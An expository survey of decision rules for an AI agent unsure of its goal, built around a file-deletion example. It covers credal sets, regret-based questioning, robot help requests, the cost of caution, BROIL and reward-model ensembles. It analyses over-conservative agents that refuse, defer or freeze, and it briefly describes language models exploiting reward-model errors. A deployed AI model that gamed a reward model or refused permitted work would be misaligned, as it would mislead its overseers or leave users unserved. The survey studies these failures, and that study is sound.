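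Bradley and Steele prove that gathering free information is always permissible under maximality. For each weighting, the actions the agent might take later include those that are best under that weighting, and Good's theorem applies to them. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better, and that we should ask only that a rule never *require* an agent to avoid free information.

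Good's theorem holds for each weighting separately, but this does not imply that the agent must read the note. Bradley and Steele explain why by comparing the credal set to a committee. Each member thinks the information would help if that member could make the later decision alone. But the committee will decide together, and a member who expects it to choose badly can reasonably prefer that it stay uninformed.

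### Planning ahead or updating differently

One remedy is for the agent to choose a plan before it reads the note and then keep to it. If the agent is sure to do so, free information can never lower its guaranteed score, because the agent can always plan to ignore it.

In the example, ignoring the note is the best plan by the worst-case rule. Always deleting the files is worth 5 whatever α and β are. Deleting them if the note names "free up space" and leaving them otherwise is worth

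4 + 3.5α − 2.5β,

which could be as high as 7.5 or as low as 1.5. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, prove this more generally. If an agent knows how likely each possibility is but nothing about how an observation relates to them, then ignoring the observation gives the best guarantee. They compare this to a doctor who knows how common flu and tuberculosis are and then learns a patient's address. The disease may be more common in some districts, but a doctor who has no idea which ones will often disregard the address.

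Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, imagine the agent playing against a bookie who chooses a probability distribution from the set. If the bookie must choose before the agent makes its observation, the agent does best to plan ahead. If the bookie can choose afterwards, the agent does best to update and then apply the worst-case rule. The first game seems a better model of the note, because the writer's reliability was already fixed when the agent opened it.

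The two methods agree if the credal set is *rectangular*. Roughly, this means that any probability the set allows for the note's contents can be combined with any weighting the set allows after each version of the note. The set in the example is not rectangular. It allows p to become 1 after either version, but both cannot happen together, because then p would have been 1 from the start. If we add the missing combinations to make the set rectangular, p ranges from 0 to 1 before the agent reads the note, and the agent leaves the files in any case. The agent is now consistent, but only because it has discarded what it knew about similar companies.

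A plan also has to cover every message the agent might receive, which is easy if the message is a note that can name only two goals but much harder if the agent reads ordinary email. A designer can instead change the update rule, as infra-Bayesianism does by counting how well the plan would have done in cases that did not occur. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* warns that choosing an update rule involves an assumption about how information came to be missing. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* proposes a model with several levels of uncertainty, in which confidences derived from the highest level effectively do not dilate, although this result rests partly on a conjecture.

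A Bayesian agent can put a probability distribution over α and β. If it treats every pair of values as equally likely, the note leaves p at 0.5, so the agent ignores the note. It could learn from records of earlier notes. Grünwald and Halpern's formula in *When Ignorance is Bliss* implies that after one earlier case in which a note correctly named "free up space", another note naming that goal would raise p to 4/7, or about 0.57. They also show that while it has few records, an agent with this kind of flat prior can do worse than one that ignores the observations, though it catches up as the records accumulate.

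### Learning from a source of unknown quality

An agent that uses the worst-case rule to plan ahead ignores the note even if it knows that the note is at worst uninformative. Suppose the note names the right goal with probability π, which is between 0.5 and 1. Following the note is then worth 1.5 + 6π, or between 4.5 and 7.5, while always deleting the files is worth 5. The agent ignores the note because 4.5 is less than 5. But it would get at most 0.5 less by following the note than it would by making the better choice, and could get as much as 2.5 less by ignoring it. An agent that minimises its largest regret over the possible values of π would follow the note.

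Che, Li and Luo chose the regret rule for this reason in *Learning Against Nature* (2026). They study an agent that sees n independent signals about which of two possibilities is true, without knowing how accurate the signals are. In their main example, the possibilities start out equally likely and every signal has the same accuracy π. The agent's regret is the squared difference between its belief and the belief it would have had if it knew π. The agent must decide in advance how to interpret every possible set of signals, so the adversary cannot pick a different π for each set.

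With one signal, the agent should assign a probability of 3/4 to the possibility the signal supports. This is midway between 1, the right belief if the signal is perfect, and 1/2, the right belief if it is useless. In the files example, an averaging agent with this belief would follow the note.

As the number of signals, n, grows, the adversary makes them less accurate, so that their advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The agent's worst-case regret therefore stays above zero however much data it collects. But if the signals have a fixed accuracy better than chance, the agent eventually learns the truth. Its error shrinks roughly as exp(−C√n) for some constant C, whereas the error of an agent that knew the accuracy would shrink exponentially in n. In large samples, the cautious agent always draws weaker conclusions than the evidence justifies.

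These results give an agent a reason to keep asking when it does not know how well an engineer understands the goal. But they hold only if the signals are independent, and an engineer who has misunderstood the goal will probably give the same wrong answer every time.

### Choosing the question

A question is useful only if some answer would change what the agent does. For example, if every reading of "remove what nobody uses" gives these files the same scores, the agent gains nothing by asking which one the engineer meant.

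Regan and Boutilier use this idea to choose questions for an agent that minimises its largest regret. The agent narrows the bounds on the rewards by asking yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?" If b is halfway between the bounds, either answer halves the gap between them. The user can also answer by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble, which is easier than naming a number.

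An agent can choose which reward to ask about by picking the one with the widest gap between its highest and lowest possible values. It can also multiply each gap by how often its current policy, or the rival policy that makes that policy's regret largest, would collect the reward, and then ask about the reward with the largest product.

Suppose the storage agent knows only that Delete scores between 0 and 10, Archive between 2 and 6, and Leave between 3 and 5, and that these scores can vary independently. It can also convert the files to another format, which scores between −20 and 1. Among single actions, Delete has the lowest maximum regret, 6, which occurs if Delete scores 0 and Archive scores 6.

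With the first method, the agent asks about converting the files, because that gap is the widest. The answer cannot change the agent's choice, since Archive always scores higher. With the second method, the agent gives converting a weight of zero and asks the engineer whether Delete scores at least 5. If the engineer says yes, Delete's largest regret falls to 1. If not, Archive and Leave each have a largest regret of 3.

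In Regan and Boutilier's 20 random test problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the second method found a policy it could prove optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. The agent learned what to do while most of its uncertainty about the goal remained. By the end, the bounds on the rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width, compared with 15.6% for the method that asks about the widest gap.

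The second method even led to better guaranteed scores than planning for the worst case did, except in the first few rounds, because it asked more useful questions. A larger problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, had 900 rewards. The regret-based agent asked about only 12% of them and reduced its regret almost to zero within 200 questions. A worst-case agent that chose its questions in the same way asked about 68%.

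These tests did not penalize the agent for asking questions, and the simulated users never made mistakes. If each question carried a penalty, the agent could stop asking once its largest regret was low enough, or once no available question would reduce that regret by more than the penalty. Regan and Boutilier left mistaken answers to future work.

### A robot that acts, asks or requests help

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) used a different test to decide when a robot arm should ask the user a question. The arm follows spoken-style instructions such as "move the cup to a bin". If there are two bins, it may be unclear which one the user means. If the robot cannot do what the user wants, asking will not help, and a person has to take the controls and show it how.

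The robot generates ten possible sequences of movements. A learned model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results. A second vision-language model then estimates the probability that each description matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

These probabilities are often overconfident, so the researchers used *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that contains the right ones at a chosen rate. They collected 80 practice tasks, half of them with ambiguous instructions, and labelled the correct options for each. A task's score is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option at any stage of the task. For a target of 85%, the threshold q is the 69th lowest of the 80 scores. On a new task, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. What it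 does next depends on what is left:

- If only one movement remains, it carries out that movement.
- If several options remain, it asks the user a question.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements, and later trains on the corrections.

If new tasks resemble the practice tasks, the set contains every correct option at least 85% of the time. Including every correct option matters because both bins fit an ambiguous instruction, so a robot that kept only one would be guessing.

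The quality of the questions depended heavily on how the model produced its probabilities. When the model stated them directly, it was often overconfident and missed correct options. When it reasoned step by step first, it treated almost every request as ambiguous, and in some versions the robot asked for clarification nearly 100% of the time. The model did best when it listed what the user might want, estimated the probability of each intention and then judged the options under each one, which is a weighting over goal hypotheses. This helps, for example, when a user asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. A model that considers left-handed users will give some probability to "none of the above".

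An earlier method that trusted the model's first choice raised the success rate in the cup task by 45 percentage points with clear instructions, but by only 15 with ambiguous ones. Calibration and questions added 15 points in the ambiguous cases. Training on people's corrections then added 15 more in both tasks with the real robot. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

The robot also needed less help than two alternatives. The table gives the share of steps in which a person intervened, counting each question as one step.

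| Task | Robot asks or requests help | Person decides when to step in | Robot requests help when its policies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block in a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The comparison would be less favourable if answering a question took as long as several steps of steering the arm.

The robot's test for asking does not depend on how much is at stake. Suppose the storage agent used it with a threshold that kept any goal with a probability of at least 0.1. At p = 0.88, both goals would remain and the agent would ask. For an averaging agent, the answer is worth only 0.6 points, so a fee of 1 point would be too high. If deleting files that people need scored −20 instead of 0, the same answer would be worth 3 points and the agent should ask. The remaining goals are the same in both cases, so a designer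 who uses this method has to consider how bad a mistake would be when choosing the error rate.

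## What caution costs in measured performance

Rules that guard against pursuing the wrong goal lose some performance whenever the agent's best guess was right. Critics often call such rules over-conservative, but they use the term for three different problems.

- *Lower average payoff.* The agent earns less over many choices than it would by following its best guess. At p = 0.5, leaving the files scores 1 point less on average than deleting them.
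- *Too many refusals or referrals.* The agent declines choices it could have made well, or hands them to a person. At p = 0.9, a truthful answer from the engineer is worth only half a point to an averaging agent, so paying 1 point to ask would be a waste. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem only in the long run, as its requests to its mentor become rare.
- *Paralysis.* Every action that would change anything looks terrible under some candidate goal. With a long enough list of goals, deleting and archiving will each be a disaster under at least one of them. An agent that plans for the worst then leaves the files however full the storage gets, unless some goal makes leaving them a disaster too.

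An agent can have one of these problems without the others. For example, it can refuse often and still earn nearly as much as a bolder agent if the choices it refuses are worth little.

### A betting game with an unknown coin

In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) compared how well agents with a single probability distribution and agents with a credal set perform in a simulated betting game. They and their colleagues have used the same game to test several other ways of forming beliefs.

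The game uses a coin whose chance of landing heads is fixed but unknown. In each round, a player sees four new tosses and can then bet on a fifth. The computer draws a price δ at random between 0 and 1, which sets the payoffs:

| Choice | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 1 − δ | −δ |
| Bet on tails | δ − 1 | δ |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of heads is ρ, a bet on heads is worth ρ − δ on average and a bet on tails is worth δ − ρ. A player who knew ρ would therefore bet on heads when the price δ was below ρ and on tails when it was above.

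Each test lasted 1,000 rounds, and players remembered all earlier tosses. The researchers used coins with a 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 chance of heads and ran 1,000 tests with each. Every player faced the same tosses and prices.

The player with a single distribution, whom the researchers call Stan (for "standard Bayesian"), starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Stan gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) and makes the bet with the higher expected value.

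The imprecise Bayesian players start with a credal set in which the probability of heads ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. Each distribution in the set counts as much as 100 earlier tosses, so after h heads in n tosses the probability ranges from (h + 1)/(n + 100) to (h + 99)/(n + 100).

*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coin that has landed heads 24 times in 25 tosses, with a bet on heads priced at 0.55. Stan assigns heads a probability of about 0.93 and bets on it. The credal set for heads still runs from 0.2 to 0.984. The lower expectation is therefore negative for both bets, at −0.35 for heads and −0.434 for tails, so a player who follows the worst-case rule abstains.

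### What each decision rule lost

The imprecise players disagree only when the price falls inside their range for the probability of heads. They then choose as follows:

- The worst-case rule abstains at every price inside the range.
- The regret rule, applied to weightings, abstains only if the price is in the middle third of the range.
- The "Pessimist" uses Hurwicz's criterion with three quarters of the weight on the worst case. It abstains if the price is in the middle half.
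- The "Optimist" puts only one quarter of the weight on the worst case and never abstains. It bets on heads if the price is below the middle of the range and on tails if it is above.
- Interval dominance permits all three choices, and the player picks one at random.

The researchers plotted average profits on graphs, but the size of the differences also follows from the rules of the game. Suppose a player bets on heads at prices below L, bets on tails at prices above U and otherwise abstains. Averaged over all prices, its expected profit per round falls short of what a player who knew ρ would earn by

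½[(ρ − L)² + (U − ρ)²].

For players who never abstain, L and U are the same. The next table applies this formula to a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads. A player who knew the bias would expect to win 20.5 points in the first 50 rounds and 410 in all 1,000. The abstention counts come from Radzvilas and colleagues' simulations.

| Player | Rounds without a bet, out of 1,000 | Shortfall in first 50 rounds | Shortfall in all 1,000 rounds |
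|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Optimist | 0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Regret rule | 25 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Pessimist | 38 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Worst-case rule | 77 | 5.6 | 7.8 |

Over a whole test, the worst-case rule loses about 2% of the available profit. Almost three quarters of that loss comes in the first 50 rounds, when the rule loses more than a quarter of the profit available in those rounds.

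Slow learning accounts for part of the loss. The midpoint of the credal set's range is (h + 50)/(n + 100), so the Optimist makes the same bets as a Bayesian who starts as if they had seen 50 heads and 50 tails. It loses about 3 points on this coin as a result. The worst-case rule uses the same credal set and loses nearly 5 points more through its refusals. With a fair coin, the Optimist's starting point is right, and the formula puts the Optimist about 0.2 points ahead of Stan over 1,000 rounds.

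The simulations gave similar results. Among the imprecise players, the Optimist did best and the worst-case rule did worst, with a detectable gap between them at every bias. The regret rule and the Pessimist did slightly worse than the Optimist except with a fair coin. Another rule, which acts on whichever probability in the range is closest to 0.5, did as well as any with a fair coin but poorly with the most biased coins. Interval dominance earned about as much as the worst-case rule, because a random choice among the three options has an expected profit of zero, the same as abstaining.

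A cautious player might accept lower profits in exchange for a smaller chance of losing money, so Radzvilas and colleagues also counted how often each player's total fell below zero. Stan did best, with the regret rule and the Pessimist close behind. The worst-case rule did worse than all three and the Optimist. Interval dominance was by far the worst, because its random choices included many bets on the less likely side of the coin.

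In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis explain that some losing bets are unavoidable in this game, so a player needs earlier winnings to cover them. A player that abstains in the early rounds has less winnings to draw on. The worst-case rule was not designed to build up winnings for later losses, since it guards against a low expected value in each choice separately.

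### Other ways of forming beliefs

If slow learning causes part of the loss, a different learning method might remove that part. The researchers tested three. The table shows the result each would give after 24 heads in 25 tosses.

| Method | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Stan | 0.93 |
| Imprecise Bayesian | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.21 to 0.98 |
| Alpha Cut, when considering a bet on heads | 0.74 to 0.98 |
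| Calibration, at a 50% significance level | 0.90 to 0.99 |

*Dempster–Shafer theory* assigns part of the agent's belief to heads, part to tails and the rest to "either", and has its own rule for combining these assignments with new evidence. The resulting range is always at least as narrow as the imprecise Bayesian one, but the difference was tiny in this game. With the worst-case rule and a coin that landed heads 90% of the time, the Dempster–Shafer player abstained in 76 rounds and the imprecise Bayesian in 77. Their profits were about the same under every decision rule.

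*Alpha Cut* discards the distributions that predict an event poorly compared with the best one in the set. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, tested a version that drops any probability for an outcome that is less than 75% of the highest. This should speed up learning, but the player applies the cut separately to heads and to tails, which raises its estimates of both.

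Suppose a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads has landed heads eight times in nine tosses, and the price is 0.7. Stan gives heads a probability of about 0.82 and correctly bets on heads. The Alpha Cut player, using the Optimist's rule, values a bet on heads at 0.22 and a bet on tails at 0.56, so it bets on tails. The imprecise Bayesian Optimist makes the same mistake, and its profits did not differ significantly overall from the Alpha Cut player's. Both matched Stan's profits with moderate coins but earned less than Stan with the most lopsided ones.

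Alpha Cut might also lead the player to accept a certain loss. If the player could buy separate bets on heads and tails at 0.6 each, it might buy both and pay 1.2 for a certain prize of 1. Peden and colleagues also tried a variant that uses only the range for whichever side has come up more often. This variant matched Stan on the most lopsided coins but was overconfident with the others.

*Calibration* starts with no distribution over the coin's bias. The player calculates a confidence interval, which contains the biases that the observed tosses do not reject at a chosen significance level. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023) tested levels of 1%, 5% and 50%. All the players did best at 50%, which gives the narrowest interval. At that level, the results for the Optimist and for a player who weighted the best and worst cases equally showed no statistically significant difference from Stan's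 at any bias, but the worst-case rule still did worse.

The same study reports that E-admissibility made the same choices as the Optimist and performed equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of E-admissibility, which permits betting on either heads or tails when the price is inside the interval, because each bet is best under some of the probabilities.

Calibration's success shows that acting on a range of probabilities need not reduce performance much. But a 50% interval can miss the true bias up to half the time. That matters little in a game of many small bets, but a designer seeking a guarantee against the worst plausible case would want the range to contain the true value far more often.

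### The ambiguity dilemma

A wide credal set represents a player's initial ignorance well, but it takes many tosses to narrow, and the player loses money in the meantime. Radzvilas and colleagues found this conflict and call it the *ambiguity dilemma*. Stan gives heads a probability of 0.5 both before any tosses and after 25 heads in 50, although the second opinion rests on far more evidence. The credal set reflects the difference by narrowing from 0.01–0.99 to about 0.17–0.83.

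All nine decision rules tested for imprecise Bayesians had this problem. A designer can reduce the loss by starting with a narrower set of priors, but that means claiming to know more than the evidence shows.

Stan also relies on such a claim. The flat prior suits this game because it treats heads and tails alike and the evidence quickly outweighs it. Radzvilas and colleagues point out that Bayesians with badly biased priors would do worse than the imprecise players. They also describe a variation in which players could bet on the share of heads in all 5,000 tosses of a test. If Stan extended its 50% estimate to the whole sequence, it would assign a high probability to a share near one half and would lose money early on whenever the coin was lopsided. A player who abstained until it had seen more tosses would do better.

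Caution may be more valuable elsewhere than it looks in this game, partly because one of the two bets always has an expected profit of at least zero, whatever the bias and the price. A player who knew the bias would therefore never need to abstain. In the files example, however, leaving the files alone is the best action under one of the goals.

The stakes are also small, since no bet can lose more than 1 point and a loss never stops a player from betting again. With the 0.9 coin, the worst-case rule lowers the score by about 8 points over 1,000 rounds, so preventing a single loss of that size in each test would make up the difference. The game has no losses that large, but an agent that deletes files people need may do damage that a thousand good deletions would not offset.

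The game understates the disadvantage of caution in one respect. Players see every toss whether they bet or not, so abstaining never slows their learning. By contrast, an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions may never find out that some of them were harmless.

The most important difference is that the tosses reveal the coin's bias. A player who starts out ignorant soon has enough evidence to act on, and the experiments mainly measure how long that takes. The player's uncertainty is estimation noise, which more tosses remove. The storage agent would not benefit from learning faster, because more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between goals that all fit its training.

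### Trading the average against the worst cases

Earlier work in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations, measured how much caution reduces performance when the reward is uncertain. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) objected in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* to planning for the average reward function, which can be reckless, and to planning for the worst one, which can lead to paralysis. Their example of paralysis is a self-driving car that decides never to merge onto a busy motorway.

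They thought the right amount of caution depends on the task. A car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road should treat it as a hazard. A robot vacuum that guesses wrong about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor would do much less harm.

Their method, known as BROIL, starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, usually a sample drawn from the posterior. It then looks for the policy that maximises

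λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of performance).

With λ = 1, the agent follows the averaging rule, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst part of the distribution. (In Hurwicz's criterion, λ was the weight on the worst case, so a high value meant the opposite.)

In the files example with p = 0.5, CVaR over the worst 5/7 of the probability gives the same lower expectations as the credal set from 0.3 to 0.7. BROIL allows random policies, so the agent can also delete the files with probability 1/6 and otherwise leave them.

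| Policy | Average | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 5 | 3 |
| Lottery | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| Leave | 4 | 3.6 |
| Archive | 4 | 3.2 |

The lottery beats Leave and Archive on both measures. That leaves Delete, the lottery and mixtures of the two, which form a line called the *efficient frontier*. Along this line, each extra point of average score lowers the score in the bad cases by 1.4 points. The agent deletes the files if λ is above about 0.58 and uses the lottery if it is below. With more goals, the frontier usually has several corners, and λ determines which one the agent chooses.

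A curve of this kind shows how much average performance a designer gives up for each degree of protection. A single comparison, such as the infra-Bayesian experiment described earlier, cannot show this, because its cautious agent could not be made slightly less cautious.

#### Performance relative to a demonstrator

Designers who use BROIL must also decide how to measure performance. They can use the policy's total reward, or they can subtract the reward the demonstrator would have received under the same reward function. Brown and colleagues call the second measure *baseline regret*. It compares the agent with the demonstrator rather than with the best possible policy.

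As in inverse reward design, the reference point affects what a cautious agent does. If the demonstrator would have left the files alone, leaving them has a CVaR of 0 and the lottery has a CVaR of −0.23, so the most cautious policy is now to always leave the files alone.

Brown and colleagues tested both versions in a small grid of red and white cells. The agent saw one demonstration, which reached the exit through white cells only. This suggested that red cells were worse than white ones, but didn't show how much worse. From some starting points the demonstrator had never visited, the shortest way out crossed red cells.

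The agent sampled 2,000 reward functions that could explain the demonstration and planned for the worst 5% of them. With λ = 0, the baseline version avoided red cells because the demonstrator had never entered them, and entering one could make the agent do much worse than the demonstrator. As λ rose, this version took the shortcut through them more readily. The version that used total reward crossed one red cell even at λ = 0, because white cells might also carry a penalty, which made a long detour through them risky.

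The researchers compared BROIL with two earlier methods, one that plans for the worst reward function and one that ignores risk. Both earlier methods try to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, and they produced erratic policies. The worst-case method avoided red cells but did not always reach the exit quickly. BROIL's baseline version had better average performance and a better CVaR than either, so on this task the worst-case method gave up average performance without gaining protection against bad outcomes.

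In this experiment the goal itself is ambiguous, and more demonstrations along the same white path would not show how bad red cells are. But the researchers scored every policy on the reward functions the agent considered possible, so the frontier shows how much performance is lost to caution if the agent's beliefs are right. If the true reward function is outside the sample, the actual loss could be larger at any value of λ.

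#### Rare but expensive failures

In another test, without demonstrations, the agent managed ageing machines in a factory and chose at each stage whether to replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts had a moderately uncertain cost. Doing nothing was cheap on average, but the chance that it would be very expensive grew as a machine aged. The agent again used 2,000 sampled reward functions, this time planning for the worst 1% of them.

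With λ = 1, the agent never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third of the four stages of ageing and always did so in the last. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the average reward but greatly improved the worst cases. This result could not have appeared in the betting game, which has no rare and very large losses.

When the agent knows how its actions affect its surroundings and can list every possible state, BROIL is a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous states and actions and to agents that do not know what their actions will do. It kept the same objective, so designers still have to choose λ, the size of the tail and the measure of performance.

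### Pessimism across several reward models

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off. They often train a *reward model* on people's comparisons between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the language model may exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that the scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls. This is called *reward over-optimisation*.

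One remedy is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and judge each answer by its lowest score. A milder version takes the average score and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models give one answer 8, 8 and 2 and another answer 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the second has the higher minimum. Choosing the second answer prevents a bad mistake if the third model's score for the first answer is accurate, but sacrifices quality if it isn't.

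The loss in quality can be systematic. If five reward models make independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, their lowest score will be about 1.16s below the true quality on average. This does not affect the ranking if s is the same for every answer, but reward models are likely to make larger errors on unusual answers, so using the lowest score would tend to rank those answers too low.

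For example, suppose an unusual answer has a true quality of 6 and s = 2, while a routine answer has a true quality of 5 and s = 0.5. Their lowest scores average about 3.7 and 4.4 respectively, so pessimistic training favours the routine answer and loses a point of quality. If more data on unusual answers reduced their s to 0.5, the unusual answer's lowest score would average about 5.4 and training would favour it instead. This part of the loss comes from estimation noise, so developers can reduce it by collecting more comparisons.

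Ambiguity about the goal causes the opposite problem, because the reward models may agree when they should not. If developers train five reward models on the storage agent's examples, all five may learn the simpler goal, "free up space". Every model then gives a high score to deleting files that people use daily, so even the lowest score is high.

An ensemble protects against a wrong goal only if at least one member has learned the intended goal, or something close to it. Training the same model several times from different random starting points does not ensure this. BROIL's sample of reward functions is more suitable because it is designed to include different explanations of the same demonstrations. To get the same benefit from an ensemble, developers would need to look for reward models that fit the training data equally well but disagree about new cases.

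## How far the choice depends on the prior, the set of weightings and the units

Levi objected that precise probabilities are arbitrary when evidence is thin. With a credal set, designers don't have to choose a single weighting, but they still have to decide how wide the set is, how to convert one goal's points into another's, and which goals to list. Any of these decisions can change what the agent does with the files.

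### Varying the prior to see whether the decision changes

Statisticians check for this kind of dependence with robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". Lavine's *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987) quotes Berger's standard that a good answer should be about the same "for any reasonable sampling model and prior distribution". According to *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014), Berger wanted this because nobody can state a prior exactly, especially in a limited time.

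In *Bayesian Robustness*, Ruggeri (2018) sets out a procedure for testing how much the answer depends on the prior. The analyst chooses a class of priors that fit the available information, calculates the answer under each and looks at how much the answers vary. The choice of prior hardly matters if they vary little. If they vary a lot, the analyst narrows the class, collects more data, or does both.

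In one of Berger's examples, an expert thinks an unknown quantity is equally likely to be above or below 0 and has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1. Both a normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution fit this opinion, but the Cauchy makes extreme values more probable. Given a measurement of 1 with a standard error of 1, the estimate is 0.69 with the normal prior and 0.52 with the Cauchy. Given a measurement of 10 with the same standard error, the estimates are 6.87 and 9.80. The choice of prior changes the estimate by 0.17 in the first case and by 2.93 in the second, so the expert's opinion is precise enough for a measurement of 1 but not for a measurement of 10.

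In the files example, deleting has the highest expected value whenever p is above 5/12, so the decision to delete is robust if every weighting in the class puts p above 5/12. It is not robust if the class covers the range from 0.3 to 0.7, which includes values below 5/12. The analyst would then want more data, but more training data of the same kind would not change p.

Economists have the same difficulty. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers a policymaker whose data narrow some features of the economy to a set of values but do not favour any value in the set. More data never change the policymaker's prior over that set, so a Bayesian choice of policy continues to depend on the prior.

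The prior sometimes makes little difference. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) compared conclusions about the oil market under one prior with those under a class of priors that the data could not revise. The intervals for the effects of an oil supply shock were similar, so the prior had little influence there. In some other applications, much of the apparent information from the data had come from the prior. The storage agent faces both kinds of case, since p matters only for files in use.

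*Partially Identified Ambiguity* describes Giacomini and Kitagawa's 2021 proposal for removing the arbitrary prior. They keep one prior over what the data can determine and combine it with every possible distribution over the rest. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* then minimises the largest regret over the resulting class of priors.

For the files, p would run from 0 to 1. An action's regret is largest when one goal has all the weight, so its largest regret over weightings equals its largest regret over goals, and the agent archives the files. This choice doesn't depend on a prior over the goals, so it would be the same even if the designers knew that nine in ten similar companies wanted files in use kept, and ignoring that knowledge is hard to justify.

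### Where the edge of the set falls

Designers who want to use what they know need a narrower set. In the next table, the best guess is p = 0.5 and the amount of contamination, ε, increases.

| ε | Range for p | Worst-case rule | Regret over weightings | Maximality permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Delete | Delete | Delete, Leave |
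| 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Leave | Delete | all three |
| 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Leave | Archive | all three |

In every row, an averaging agent that keeps to the best guess deletes the files. The worst-case rule switches to Leave at ε = 0.25, where the range extends 1/8 to each side of 0.5 and both actions guarantee 3.75. A designer could not determine from the training data whether ε should be 0.24 or 0.26.

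The dependence becomes clearer if we write l and u for the lower and upper ends of the range. Delete guarantees 10l and Leave guarantees 5 − 2u, so the worst-case rule prefers Delete when 10l + 2u > 5. Dividing by 12 gives

(5l + u)/6 > 5/12.

An averaging agent prefers Delete when p > 5/12. If p ranges from l to u, the worst-case rule makes the same choice between Delete and Leave as an averaging agent that sets p to (5l + u)/6, which is about 0.37 for the range from 0.3 to 0.7. The lower end counts five times as much as the upper end because Delete's value varies five times as much with p as Leave's does. Using regret over weightings gives the same choice as averaging with p at the midpoint, (l + u)/2.

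So the claim that these rules escape arbitrary priors is too strong. They avoid choosing a single weighting, but where the set of weightings ends is still an arbitrary choice. The best guess also still matters, since the worst-case rule switches to Leave at ε of about 0.12 when the best guess is 0.45 and at about 0.42 when it is 0.6. Maximality comes closest to supporting the claim, because it permits both Delete and Leave when the weightings disagree. But its verdict also depends on where the set ends, as the earlier ranges starting at 0.41 and 0.42 showed.

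Some edges of a set of priors are easier to defend than others. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, lists Berger's criteria for a class of priors. The class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the uncertainty, and possible to extend to problems with more unknowns. Pericchi also distinguishes a class of reasonable priors, each of which someone could sensibly hold, from a reasonable class of priors, whose individual members don't matter. A designer who takes the first view can defend an edge of 0.3 by describing a well-informed person who would hold that prior. This limits where the edge can go, but not precisely enough to choose between 0.30 and 0.31.

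Additional assumptions can greatly narrow a class of priors. In an example from Berger and O'Hagan that Ruggeri reports, the analyst knows only the prior probabilities of six intervals. After one observation, the probability that the unknown quantity lies between 0 and 1 could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.60. If the prior must also have a single peak, the range shrinks to between 0.32 and 0.45. But a list of goals has no natural order, so designers cannot assume a single peak.

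If a class of priors is loosened too far, more data may not narrow the range of conclusions. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) describes classes for which the possible conclusions remain as far apart as they can be, no matter how many data points the analyst collects. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, suggest that robustness and learning conflict. In one of their examples, a tight constraint on how probable the priors make the data keeps the conclusions stable but prevents learning, while relaxing it allows learning but makes the conclusions unstable.

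### Converting one goal's points into another's

The table of scores assumes that one point means the same in both columns. Suppose a point under "remove what nobody uses" is worth three points under "free up space". The second column becomes 0, 6 and 15. At p = 0.5, the average scores are 5 for Delete, 6 for Archive and 9 for Leave, so the averaging agent now leaves the files. The largest regrets become 15, 9 and 7, so the regret rule also switches from Archive to Leave.

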